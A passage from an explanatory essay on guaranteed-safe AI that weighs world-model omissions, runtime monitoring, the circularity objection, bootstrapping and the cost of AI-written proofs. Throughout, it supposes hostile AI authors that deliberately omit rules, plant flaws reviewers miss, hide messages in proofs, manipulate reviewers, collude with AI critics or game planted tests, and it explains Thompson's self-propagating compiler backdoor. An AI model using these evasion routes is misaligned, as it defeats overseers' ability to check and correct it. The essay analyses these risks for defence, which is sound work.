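Loosening the rules makes a model too permissive, which is the safer kind of error for a safety proof. But an AI rewarded for proving safety has an incentive to leave behaviours out of the model, because it then has fewer to prove safe. Recordings can expose such an omission only if they contain the missing behaviour. In one test that SIGOPS describes, the recordings never included one of a lock's operations, so the test provided no evidence about that part of the model. Cheng and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee Specula's models are complete.

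### Models that fit the past

AI does worse in tests of writing scientific simulations, though mostly when it has to write the code without much help. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) found that 46% of the newest models' scripts for simulating molecules were accurate by automated criteria. In *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026), no AI model produced a valid file when asked to write a complete simulation of a pipe network in the language Modelica.

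A simulation that runs and reproduces the past perfectly can be more dangerous than one that doesn't run, because people will notice the one that doesn't run. Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, tested simulators that AI had written from rules and records, for processes such as handling loan applications. In the loan records, every applicant took exactly one day to complete a form. One simulator reproduced every recorded outcome, but it ignored the time in the records and always used one day. When the researchers tested what would happen if an applicant finished in one second, the simulator's result was a day late.

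The time spent on the form, like the rain on the tank, never varied in the records, so no comparison with the records could reveal the mistake. Simulators written by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gave 277 wrong answers to such what-if questions, or 4.4% of their answers. For 207 of those wrong answers, the simulator had reproduced the relevant history exactly. The simulators did much worse when the process itself changed, getting 47.1% of answers wrong after the researchers added one worker to a team.

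The researchers solved this by varying the inputs themselves. For example, they made another applicant take an hour longer and checked that the simulator's output changed. With these tests, only 5 wrong answers got through, and the system still answered about 80% of the questions. But when the extra worker joined, it declined to answer any. The tests also relied on written rules for how each process works. Nobody has such rules for the weather, so for a real tank someone would have to pour in water and measure what happens.

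### Omissions, accidental and deliberate

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) examines what happens when an AI plans with a model that lacks one rule. The rule, a tiebreak in a small board game, decided only 2.5% of games with random moves but about half of the games between competent players. An AI that was not told about the tiebreak wrote a model that passed every test on a sample of random games. A planning program that also lacked the rule won about 40% of its games against an opponent that had it, compared with about 50% when both had it.

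If an omitted rule matters in a fraction *r* of random tests, the probability that *N* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. The missing tiebreak rule goes undetected about 60% of the time in 20 games and about 8% of the time in 100. Giving the AI more examples did not fix the model. The AI correctly translated the rules it was given into code, but it did not work out the missing one, even from examples in which that rule applied.

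Planning makes such gaps more dangerous, because an AI that searches for the plan with the best predicted result tends to favour plans whose results the model overestimates. The *ε* people measured in ordinary operation may therefore be too low for the situations the AI creates. Aguilar Martín built another game to show an extreme case. A faulty model passed a test on 2,000 random games with no mismatches, but a planner that used it lost every game. Replacing one of the random games with a game by a competent player exposed the fault. People should therefore also test a world model in the situations that the AI's plan would lead to.

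A hostile author can choose an omission with *r* so small that random tests will almost certainly miss it. Experts who read the model may miss it too, because a wrong line about rain is easier to spot than a missing one.

One defence is for the model to include claims about totals that people can measure. For example, a model of a water tank might include the claim that the level falls by between 0.2 and 0.6 whenever the valve is shut. This covers all causes together, including any that a list of everything that adds or removes water might leave out, and anyone can compare it with readings from the tank. But this works only for conditions that have occurred while somebody was measuring. For other conditions, people need their own knowledge of the system or have to trust the AI that wrote the model, which is what the circularity objection is about.

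### Missing data and complexity

Some critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that anyone can build the world models it needs, with or without AI's help. They point to the Mars rover Perseverance, which landed in 2021. Engineers formally verified its landing software, but the proofs covered only the program's internal behaviour, not the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate only about a fifth of the risk comes from software.

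Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a cell designed to be simple. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. To predict in this way whether a new virus would harm someone, scientists would have to simulate years of activity in that person's whole body, starting from data about its condition that nobody could collect.

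Supporters reply that a safety proof needs reliable limits, not an exact simulation. To show that a virus cannot infect people, for example, it may be enough to show that no pairing of one of its proteins with a protein on the surface of human cells would let it in. Conservative models usually exclude some useful options, and this one would rule out some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

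The reply makes the problem much smaller but does not remove it. Biologists would still need a way to predict protein interactions without ever missing a dangerous one. The check also covers only one route to harm. For example, someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a person's cells. Supporters think the approach suits power grids and supply chains better than chatbots, because it works best where the science is solid and the outcome does not depend on what particular individuals do.

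Dalrymple and colleagues answer more generally that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably, which it could do only if the world were predictable enough to model. This is a good argument that an accurate model can exist. But the AI's own understanding might be in a form that nobody can read, so people might not be able to get a model they can audit.

### How capable the model has to be

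Another objection is that a useful world model would have to be almost as capable as the AI it is meant to check. Suppose an AI writes a program that may contain a hidden security flaw. To distinguish the flawed program from a safe one, the world model would have to represent how code behaves nearly as well as the AI does. Otherwise, a conservative verifier has to reject both programs, and people can never run any of the AI's code. Making the model more conservative would only lead to more rejections.

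Defenders of the plan reply that the model only has to predict what the specification mentions, and only for outputs the AI is allowed to produce. Engineers don't have to model the climate to show that a bridge would survive an earthquake of a given strength. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so a world model may be much simpler than the AI that acts in it.

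The 2026 proofs about real software support this reply in the case the critics chose. The Signal project's description of a processor was not intelligent, but together with an explicit security property it was enough to distinguish the correct code from two versions with known bugs. Finding the proofs was the part that required intelligence. But this worked because people could state precisely which flaws they wanted to rule out, and because a processor, like chess, follows rules that people designed.

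The objection is stronger for a specification such as "nobody comes to harm." Almost anything can affect whether a person is harmed, so a model that predicts harm may have to predict nearly everything else. So how capable the model has to be depends largely on how broad the specification is.

### Monitoring the system in use

The monitoring that Ammann proposed, with a backup system ready to take over, could detect that the model leaves out rain. The model predicts that the tank's level will fall by 0.2 to 0.6 per step when the valve is shut. Rain adds 0.5 per step, so the actual change is between a fall of 0.1 and a rise of 0.3, and an accurate sensor reveals the error on the first rainy step. If the level has risen from 7.8 to 8.1, it will take at least four more steps to pass 9.

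The valve is already shut, so a more cautious controller could do nothing more with it, and the backup needs a drain. If the drain removes 1 unit per step, the level falls even in this rain. The backup also needs its own safety proof, based on weaker assumptions, such as rain never adding more than 1 unit per step. Switching the system off is not always an option. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which needs a backup that can bring it to a safe stop.

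In the black-box simplex architecture, the main controller may act only while the backup could still rescue the system. People then need to verify the main controller only a few steps ahead, which keeps *n* small. The long-term guarantee depends instead on the backup's simpler model.

A safety guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring helps test whether it is. Monitoring is therefore useful even with a guarantee, although one critic has remarked that it is an excellent idea that would be pointless if people really had one. It can test the model only on quantities that somebody measures, and it helps only if the warning comes before the harm. A laboratory, for example, cannot recall a dangerous DNA sequence after a customer has used it. An AI that deliberately leaves something out of the model could choose an omission whose first sign is the harm itself.

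## The circularity objection

People would not have to worry about deliberate omissions if they had good reason to trust the AI that wrote the world model. But guaranteed-safe AI is a plan for using AI that nobody yet has good reason to trust. The circularity objection turns this into an argument against the plan:

1. The plan needs AI capable enough to model the world and write specifications.
2. AI that capable may be dangerous or deceptive.
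3. People cannot rely on the work of such an AI without a guarantee that it is safe.
4. The guarantee is made of that AI's work.
5. Therefore the plan assumes the trust it is supposed to create.

Supporters of the plan want guarantees because they accept that advanced AI may be dangerous. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI trained on human feedback might take control of the feedback instead of doing what people want. They also expect AI to write the world model for systems that deal with something as complex as the world economy.

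One commenter in the online discussion of the 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues doubted that the plan would work but thought it worth exploring as a long shot. The commenter added that anyone pessimistic about safely using vast amounts of AI labour for safety research should lower their confidence in the plan accordingly. Using that labour safely would presumably require some other protection, such as tight control of the AI or a restriction to narrow systems, so the plan would depend on another safety method that works before any guarantee exists.

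### How much of the work needs advanced AI

The objection does not apply to the water tank, because an engineer can write the tank's model and specification without any AI. It also does not apply where people already have a slower method they trust. In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026), an untrusted AI proposes several actions in a row.

A trusted verifier rejects any unsafe step in the AI's proposed sequence, and another trusted test cuts the sequence short where it becomes too costly. The system carries out the steps that pass and leaves the rest to a conventional solver, such as an optimisation program. The solver could have planned everything itself, so the AI only saves computation.

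*Containment Verification* (2026) limits its proof to a program that stands between an AI agent and the outside world. The proof holds whichever action of the permitted types the agent chooses, so people do not have to trust the AI model, its training or its instructions. They still have to trust the policy that the program enforces, the definitions that link the model to the running software, the verifier and its compiler, and a small piece of code that passes on the agent's actions. They also have to make sure that every outside effect goes through the program. A policy of this kind might stop an agent from emailing an unapproved address, but not from misleading somebody at an approved one.

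In the discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, a defender of the plan gave similar examples of narrow specifications: the AI never copies itself to an external computer, never communicates outside a trusted channel, or never tampers with a particular sensor. People could plausibly write the models for these with little help.

They would need much more help with a specification about harm to a city's residents. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Leaving people's behaviour open in the model avoids this, but may make it impossible to prove anything useful. The objection is therefore stronger the broader the task, and broad tasks are what make advanced AI both attractive and dangerous.

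### Running the author before a guarantee exists

Even if people check everything an AI writes, they have to run the AI first. It could try to escape from its computer or manipulate the people who read its drafts, and a proof checker doesn't prevent either of these.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that confinement can work only on relatively weak AI, because the people who operate it are "not secure systems". He compared them to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the design of an air conditioner but cannot work out why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws they do not know. People also understand their own minds poorly, so a superintelligent AI might manipulate them in ways they would not recognise even if they saw its strategy.

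Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the AI writing the proofs need not be that capable. They use Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which rank systems by how dangerous their abilities are. In their summary, level 4 and above generally means human-level or superhuman intelligence, with much greater potential for misuse and independent action. They think AI below level 4 could do much of the proof work nearly as well as experts without raising significant safety concerns.

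People can also limit how much information an AI can convey when it writes a proof. If the AI must prove that its solution is correct and unique, it can only give that solution or withhold it, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. The proof itself could contain a hidden message, so only a machine should read it. When a task has several acceptable solutions, people can instead limit how much information the AI's choice among them may carry.

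This does not work for specifications. Many specifications may be reasonable, and people have to read and discuss them before choosing one. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI say the approach is meant for systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. Such a system would be a poor choice for interviewing people about what they want. ARIA's first thesis accordingly limited the AI conducting these interviews to roughly human-level ability. Whether people can rely on weaker systems for this work depends on how well staged construction works.

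### Work that people can use without trusting its author

People can rely on a proof even if a dangerous AI wrote it. According to *Provably safe systems*, machines can validate safety proofs "independent of the alignment status" of the AI systems that wrote them.

The circularity objection is also distinct from a purely logical objection based on Gödel's theorem, which limits what a system can prove about its own soundness. Guaranteed-safe AI does not need the AI to prove its own soundness, because the proofs are checked by a separate program that people have independent reasons to trust.

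Specifications and world models have no equivalent of a proof kernel, the small trusted program that checks proofs. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes a design called Engineer AI in which neural networks propose safety proofs and conventional software checks them. The design still needs a world model and a shared understanding with the user about what the device should do.

The defender in the discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper assumed that the AI serving as the world model would not be a schemer, an AI that hides its aims until it can act on them. The defender thought an AI was unlikely to become one unless people trained it to pursue goals or to imitate something that might scheme, such as a person. The critic replied that an AI may have to pursue goals to reason well about the world. If people could make an equally capable AI that they knew was not a schemer, they could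 use it to monitor the original AI, and scheming would no longer be a substantial threat. Both agreed that ruling out scheming would require some additional property, such as the model being readable by people.

The objection is strongest when the world model is a neural network that nobody can interpret. If an AI instead writes the model as a short program, people can audit the program without knowing whether the AI is scheming. They might ask another AI to help with the audit, but Yudkowsky warns in *AGI Ruin* that sufficiently intelligent systems could cooperate against them. For example, an AI that designs a machine could offer the AI checking the design a share of whatever it gains. So people still need to be able to judge some of the work themselves.

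### Whether judging work is easier than producing it

The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that people can judge such work well enough. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) compares them to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client does not know enough to see that this is impossible or to tell a good expert from a bad one, and may not notice when the work has failed. Trial and error does not help, because people can only fix failures they notice.

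In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth applies this to proofs. Suppose an AI supplies a proof that a particular fridge is the best one for Wentworth's long-term values. Even if a proof-checking kernel confirmed every step, Wentworth could not tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right, because he does not understand those values well enough.

A review of Wentworth's 2023 post replies that people can often understand an idea they could not have invented. If they could not understand such ideas, someone with a correct solution to the alignment problem would find it no easier to convince others than someone with a wrong one. The reviewer thought delegating the research could have some value if people moved slowly and had strong protection against deception, but acknowledged that nobody knew how to build that protection.

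Wentworth attributes to Christiano the view that checking is generally easy. Several commenters objected that Christiano claims only that checking is easier than producing. A buyer can tell that a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. Wentworth answered that a single property people cannot verify is enough to block delegation if their survival depends on it. One of his examples is whether an AI's concepts of "human" and "dead" apply to new situations the same way people's do. A safety specification that uses these words raises the same problem.

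Results in computer science support parts of both positions. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato) formalizes the common belief that finding true statements about programs is harder than checking proposed ones. But writing a program that has some property can be easier than checking whether an arbitrary program has it. For example, it is easy to write a program that stops, but no program can decide for every program whether it stops.

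People who can't tell whether a program will stop can reject it and ask for a clearer one. Guaranteed-safe AI similarly rejects systems without certificates. This works well for proofs, because the kernel determines what counts as clear. But a person judging whether a specification is clear may be wrong, and a hostile author will look for flaws that seem harmless. Reviewers of scientific papers can do their job partly because nobody expects them to catch every error, whereas one missed error in a safety specification could cause a disaster.

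Defenders of delegation reply that a flaw can be hard to find but easy to confirm. One defender looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. People could therefore ask other AI systems to search for flaws, and check what they find. But while anyone can settle a dispute about a program's behaviour by running it, that test cannot settle whether a specification should protect a remote village from power cuts.

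How well people judge work also depends on the field. In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter argued that in mathematics, computer science and physics, people recognise robust formulations much more easily than they produce them. *Can we safely automate alignment research* finds that human evaluation has a decent record in sciences such as biology and physics, and a worse one in philosophy and futurism. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* is therefore most optimistic about research that people can evaluate with experiments and formal methods.

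A model of a power grid is closer to physics, since engineers can compare many of its predictions with measurements, though not its predictions about failures that have never occurred. A broad definition of harm is closer to philosophy. Companies that want to automate other kinds of research have a commercial reason to develop better ways to evaluate AI's work. But *Can we safely automate alignment research* warns that the stakes may be lower in those fields and that the methods may come too late.

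Wentworth advises people to learn more about the problems they want to delegate. Even partial knowledge makes them more likely to notice an error. For a grid, engineers who could have written a simpler model themselves are better able to audit an AI's model.

### How much risk the proof leaves

A simple bound shows how much the guarantee depends on this judgement. Suppose that a system causes a harm that people wanted to prevent. Then at least one of the following must be true:

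- The checker accepted an invalid proof.
- The specification allowed the harm.
- The world did something that the model does not cover.
- None of these errors occurred, but the system still violated the specification. The proof limits the probability of this to *p*.

The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

P(harm) ≤ P(checker wrong) + P(specification wrong) + P(model wrong) + *p*.

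The errors do not have to be independent. The table uses illustrative values.

| Source of risk | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Checker wrong | 0.000001 | 0.001% |
| Specification wrong | 0.05 | 49.95% |
| World model wrong | 0.05 | 49.95% |
| Proved bound | 0.0001 | 0.1% |
| Total | 0.100101 | 100% |

The specification and the world model account for 99.9% of the total. A perfect checker and a proof that failure is impossible would reduce it only from 0.100101 to 0.1. Halving the probability that the specification is wrong would reduce it to about 0.075. To bring the total to one in a thousand, people would have to cut the probability of error in the specification and the world model from one in 20 each to about one in 2,200 each.

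The checker's value may be too low, given the flaws AI found in proof checkers in 2026. But even if that value were one in a thousand, the checker would contribute only about 1% of the total.

The true risk may be well below the bound, because a wrong specification or model does not always lead to harm. But a hostile author would choose errors that cause harm.

The same method shows where the circularity remains. Let *h* be the probability that the specification's author is hostile, and suppose that a hostile author always plants a flaw. Let *m* be the probability that reviewers miss a planted flaw, and *a* the probability that an honest author's specification is still wrong after review. Then

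P(specification wrong) = *hm* + (1 − *h*)*a*.

If *m* is 0.62 and *a* is 0.02, the result is 0.05 when *h* is 0.05, as in the table, and 0.32 when *h* is 0.5. People therefore need to know how trustworthy the author is before they can say how strong the guarantee is, as the objection claims.

But if reviewers miss only 2% of planted flaws, the result is 0.02 whatever *h* is, so the author's honesty no longer matters. The circularity objection therefore depends largely on how well people can detect flaws that an AI has deliberately hidden. The available tests mostly involve ordinary mistakes, and reviewers often miss those, as GPT-6 Astra did on the FaithAlign benchmark.

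## Bootstrapping from weaker or narrower systems

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can answer the circularity objection by arguing that people don't have to trust an advanced AI at the start. People can begin with tools they already trust and AI systems too limited to do great harm. They can use these to build checkers, specifications and world models, and then run stronger systems only under the resulting guarantees. This is *bootstrapping*, and Omohundro's scaffolding plan was an early version of it.

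### A sequence for a power grid

Suppose engineers want an AI to design a controller for a power grid. They could work in five stages:

1. The engineers choose a small proof checker. They trust it because many people have read it, attacked it and written alternatives. The next stage inherits the checker, along with any flaw those people missed.
2. A limited AI writes a faster checker and a proof that it is sound, and the original checker checks the proof. The engineers don't have to trust the AI, but they do have to read the soundness statement carefully. The next stage inherits a checker that can handle much longer proofs.
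3. The limited AI helps the engineers write a world model and a specification. No program can confirm that these are right, so the engineers rely on measurements, their own judgement and the AI being too weak to hide a flaw from them. The next stage inherits the model and specification, including any mistakes.
4. A much stronger AI designs a controller and proves that it meets the specification. The engineers trust the software and hardware that confine this AI, but not the AI itself. The next stage inherits a controller with a proof.
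5. The engineers run the controller, with monitoring and a backup. They trust it as far as they trust the checker, the model and the specification. The next project inherits records of how the grid behaved.

Con-leche, the Lean kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent, is an example of the second stage. There is also some evidence that the confinement in the fourth stage could work. Ammann points to HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the attackers were not superhuman AI systems.

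The third stage is the weakest, because a flaw there makes the later proof less valuable without making it invalid. The guarantee also covers only the grid controller, so it does not show that the strong AI would model a disease outbreak honestly. If people let that AI write the next world model, the circularity objection applies again.

### Thompson's compiler

Programmers have long built compilers in stages. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into binary code that a computer runs. The standard C compiler on Unix was written in C, so programmers needed an existing C compiler to compile it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how a flaw can pass from one compiler to the next without appearing in the source code.

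Thompson began with a harmless example. C programmers write a vertical tab as `\v`. To support this, the compiler's developers first add a line to its source code that defines `\v` as character number 11. After compiling that version, they can change the line to define `\v` as `\v`. This circular definition works because the existing binary supplies the number. The source code no longer contains the 11, and each new compiler gets it from the previous one.

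Thompson hid a backdoor in the same way. When the altered compiler compiled the Unix login program, it made the program accept a password that Thompson knew. When it compiled a new version of the compiler, it inserted the code for both of these behaviors. Thompson could then delete that code from the compiler's source. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered compiler would reproduce the backdoor.

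Accounts differ on whether anyone noticed Thompson's attack. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson used it on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. The online notes *Trusting Trust* report that somebody saw the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself and rebuilt it from assembly code, accidentally removing the backdoor.

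Wheeler describes a deliberate way to detect such an attack. People need the suspect compiler's binary *A*, its source code *s*, and a different compiler *T*. They first confirm that *A* reproduces itself when it compiles *s*. Then they take three steps:

1. They compile *s* with *T* to get a new compiler, *X*. It should behave as *s* describes, although its binary code will usually differ from *A*'s because *T* translates differently.
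2. They compile *s* with *X* to get *Y*.
3. They compare *Y* with *A*. If *A* is an honest translation of *s*, then *A* and *X* behave in the same way, so both produce the same binary from *s*, and *Y* is identical to *A*.

A backdoor like Thompson's makes the two files differ, unless *T* inserts the same one. *T* may contain other backdoors, as long as they don't affect this result. A match shows that the binary corresponds to its source code, but people still have to read the source to find out whether it is harmless.

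The developers of GNU Guix, a system for building and installing software, addressed the problem by starting from a tiny program. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how more than 22,000 packages now trace back to this program, which is 357 bytes long. People can compare it with its written form byte by byte. According to GNU Guix's manual, the program builds a series of slightly more capable tools, which lead to a simple C compiler and then to the usual GNU software. People still have to trust the hardware, where Thompson warned that a flaw would be even harder to detect.

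Developers of proof checkers can use both methods, but Wheeler's comparison does not work for world models. Two honest engineers will write different models of the same grid, so a difference between the models is not evidence of dishonesty.

A flaw in a specification can also pass from stage to stage even when it is visible. Suppose the limited AI defines "harmed by a power cut" in a way that leaves out people who use medical equipment at home. Every later specification that uses this definition leaves them out too.

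### How errors accumulate

Suppose that each of ten stages independently has a 2% chance of adding a fault that nobody detects. The probability that at least one stage does so is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

Some stages matter less than others. If a proof-search tool is faulty, a sound checker still rejects its invalid proofs. If only three of the ten stages add something people have to trust, the risk is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%.

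People can reduce the risk further by rechecking every stage from the start. If a second review catches 90% of the remaining faults, the chance of a fault in each stage falls to 0.2%. But the second review may have the same blind spots as the first, especially if AI systems trained on much of the same text carry out both. If it misses half of the remaining faults for this reason and catches 90% of the rest, it catches only 45% overall.

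| Second review of all ten stages | Chance of a fault per stage | Chance of at least one fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 18% |
| Catches 90% of remaining faults | 0.2% | 2% |
| Catches 45%, because of shared blind spots | 1.1% | 10.5% |

Shared blind spots can also cause the same fault in several stages. Before the second review, this makes the chance of at least one fault lower than 18%, because faults tend to occur together or not at all. But when they occur, a reviewer with the same blind spot is likely to miss them all.

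A second review therefore needs different tools as well as different people. Anyone who rechecked Thompson's compiler by recompiling it with itself would have reproduced the backdoor. Wheeler notes that outsiders can apply his test to a compiler already in use, and that several groups can repeat it to strengthen the evidence.

Mistakes can also grow when an AI learns from its own translations, as Szegedy warned. One proposed filter keeps a translated statement only if it can be proved and is as useful as the original for proving other results. This should remove many trivial statements, but a subtle mistake could still get through.

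All these figures are for accidental faults. If an AI plants a flaw deliberately, the risk depends on how well reviewers find hidden flaws.

### Weaker general systems as checkers

One form of bootstrapping uses an older, weaker AI to check a newer one. People have had longer to study the older system, and it is probably less able to deceive them. If each new system is only slightly stronger than its checker, the checker may be able to follow most of the newer system's work.

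The evidence for this is weak. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, most of the faults that GPT-5.2 reported in newer models' translations were false alarms, and nobody checked how many real faults it missed.

A weak checker may also lack the knowledge to judge a design. In the discussion of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a commenter with experience in quantum chemistry imagined an AI designing tiny machines that depend on effects the usual approximations cannot simulate reliably. People might then need a superintelligent AI to interpret the design. One possible answer from the same discussion is to have AI develop better simulation tools first and to test any design under tight security. Until those tools exist, people can reject designs they cannot check, though they will lose some useful ones.

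*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* criticises AI companies for planning to use slightly superhuman AI to align much stronger AI. The essay argues that nobody knows how hard the problem is and nobody has tried the method. It compares the companies to a NASA that plans to land on the moon with wooden rockets and considers switching from maple to oak good progress.

Guaranteed-safe AI avoids this objection for proofs, because checking a proof does not require an AI. But a weaker AI that reviews specifications and world models still has to understand them.

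### Narrow systems

Another option is to use AI that can do only one job. An AI that only proves theorems does not need to know about people, so it has little ability to manipulate them. AlphaProof showed in 2024 that a specialised prover could be very capable. But general-purpose models have since written some of the longest proofs, and developers may have little reason to build a narrow system if a general one works as well.

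Narrow systems are less promising for writing specifications and world models. In Cornish and colleagues' tests, the four systems specialised in translation silently corrected false statements much more often than general-purpose ones. A system that models a power grid also needs information about customers and the weather, so it cannot be as narrow as a prover.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes having powerful neural networks discover new algorithms and write them as ordinary code with proofs. People would run only the code, so the deployed product would be narrow even though the AI that wrote it need not be. In Tegmark's example, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invents a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, and people ask him for the algorithm as code and verify it instead of having him steer the rocket.

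When Tegmark gave this talk, AI could write both the code and the proof for 82% of test specifications in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The software projects of 2026 were far larger than these tests. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. If so, stronger AI would make the approach more useful. But some skills, such as talking to patients, may be hard to capture in code that anyone can verify. People also have to confine the network while it writes the code and proofs.

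### Several systems that criticise one another

People can also have several independently built systems look for flaws in each other's work. A planted flaw then goes unreported only if every other system misses or conceals it, and people can often confirm a flaw once it is pointed out.

Some evidence suggests that AI critics are useful. During the Fermat project, one agent caught a false lemma that another had approved. On the CLEVER benchmark, systems using two other companies' models also found nearly all of the faulty problems that Claude had identified, though this agreement provides little information about faults that all three systems missed.

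The critics may also cooperate to deceive people, as Yudkowsky warned. Wheeler similarly notes that a patient attacker could alter several compilers. People can use systems from different companies and keep them from communicating. They can also plant flaws and count how many the critics report, though a critic that recognises the test might report only the planted ones.

### Whether people can keep up

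Much stronger AI may arrive before people finish the early stages of bootstrapping. In ARIA's 2025 interview, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. A co-author of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* later wrote that the plan was "probably not going to happen in time" and was concerned that nobody had built simple prototypes.

ARIA's first thesis included a plan to gain time, in which governments and companies might agree to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Dalrymple thought such an agreement could hold if people could make superhuman AI safe to use freely within 15 years, and if the guaranteed systems meanwhile provided more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. By May 2026, Ammann considered a timely international agreement less likely and had shifted the programme's focus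 to making society more resilient.

Supporters can reply that stronger AI also speeds up bootstrapping and that the early stages are useful even if nobody completes the later ones. ARIA's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and water systems from cyberattacks. The firewall would be useful even if nobody builds a full model of those systems, but it would not make a much stronger AI safe to run.

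People may also gradually stop understanding what they approve. By the tenth stage, a specification may use thousands of definitions from earlier stages, and busy reviewers may read only an AI's summary. Ammann hopes that better tools will let a small team oversee a much larger number of AI agents by pointing people to the most important decisions and recording where each one came from. Ammann also lists as an open question whether people should assume that the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

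If an AI decides what people should read, it can direct them away from a flaw. Suppose there are 10,000 definitions and people have time to read 500. If they choose the 500 at random, they have only a 5% chance of reading the one definition that contains a planted flaw. Random checks are much better at exposing careless work. If one definition in 100 is wrong, the sample will contain about five errors. To guard against a single planted flaw, people would have to keep each stage small enough to read in full. This would slow the work and make it more likely that a stronger AI arrives first.

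## How AI-written proofs change what is feasible

How quickly people can work through these stages depends on how much of the work AI can take over. Producing a guarantee requires finding the proof, checking it, writing the specification and world model, and auditing them. AI has greatly reduced the human effort needed to find proofs, but has done much less to reduce the effort of deciding what to prove.

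### What a proof cost before AI

The operating system kernel seL4 provides a baseline. Klein (2009) describes how a research team proved that its 8,700 lines of C do what an abstract specification requires. (Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines, because the proof leaves out the code that starts the machine.)

The seL4 team wrote the abstract specification in about 4 person-months. The proof took about 20 person-years, or 60 times the effort. About nine of those person-years went into proof tools and libraries, and the other 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. The longest stage took eight person-years, and 80% of that effort went into invariants. The finished proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. For comparison, Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are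 eight times as long as the compiler.

The search for a proof also exposed problems in the system. During the longest stage, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to a more detailed one. About half of these changes related to bugs in the algorithms or the design. People who spend years on a proof get to know the system and notice when a requirement makes no sense. If an AI finds the proof in a week, the team loses this benefit unless the AI reports every change it would make and somebody thinks about each one.

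| Cost | seL4 | When AI writes the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the proof | About 20 person-years, including tools | Mostly computing time |
| Checking the proof | Computing time | More computing time, because AI-written proofs are often very long |
| Writing the specification and model | About 4 person-months for the abstract specification | AI can write drafts, but people have to decide what they want |
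| Auditing | Partly a by-product of the proof work | A separate job for people, with help from AI |

How much a project saves depends on how it divides its effort. If a fraction *f* of the human effort goes into finding the proof, and AI removes all of it, the total falls by a factor of

1/(1 − *f*).

The abstract specification and proof of seL4 took 244 person-months, 240 of them for the proof. If AI wrote the proof, the human effort for these two parts would fall by a factor of 61. For a project that spends half its effort on modelling and auditing that people must still do, it would fall only by a factor of 2.

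AI can also reduce the work of changing a verified system. When seL4's developers added a simple system call, they needed a day to design and write it and just under a week to adjust the proof. A deeper change affected less than 5% of the code, but re-verification took about a person-year. World models also need frequent changes as people learn more about the system. An AI could repair the proof each time, but people would still have to review the new assumptions.

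### Finding the proof

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that even fairly simple guarantees about software required highly specialised labour. They argued that their approach was still feasible because AI could probably do much of this work at a near-expert level. Results from 2026 support this argument for mathematics and software. Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and proved that code from 123 libraries would not crash.

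Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued the opposite in an October talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, and likes formal verification as one method among several, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

One of the talk's targets is proofs about a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. A proof could treat the weights as real numbers to make the problem easier, but computers round their numbers, so the proof may be wrong about the network that people run. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0.

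Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI largely agree, and plan to check what a large model proposes rather than prove anything about its weights. This works well if the model's output is a program or a schedule, which a verifier can examine in full before anyone uses it. Checking is harder if a neural network has to run the grid itself, because the proof has to cover the network's response to every situation. Such a network can be far smaller than a language model, and Ammann hopes that learned certificates will make these proofs possible. But the large AI-written proofs of 2026 were about mathematics, conventional programs and processors, so they provide little evidence about neural controllers.

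### Stating and modelling the claim

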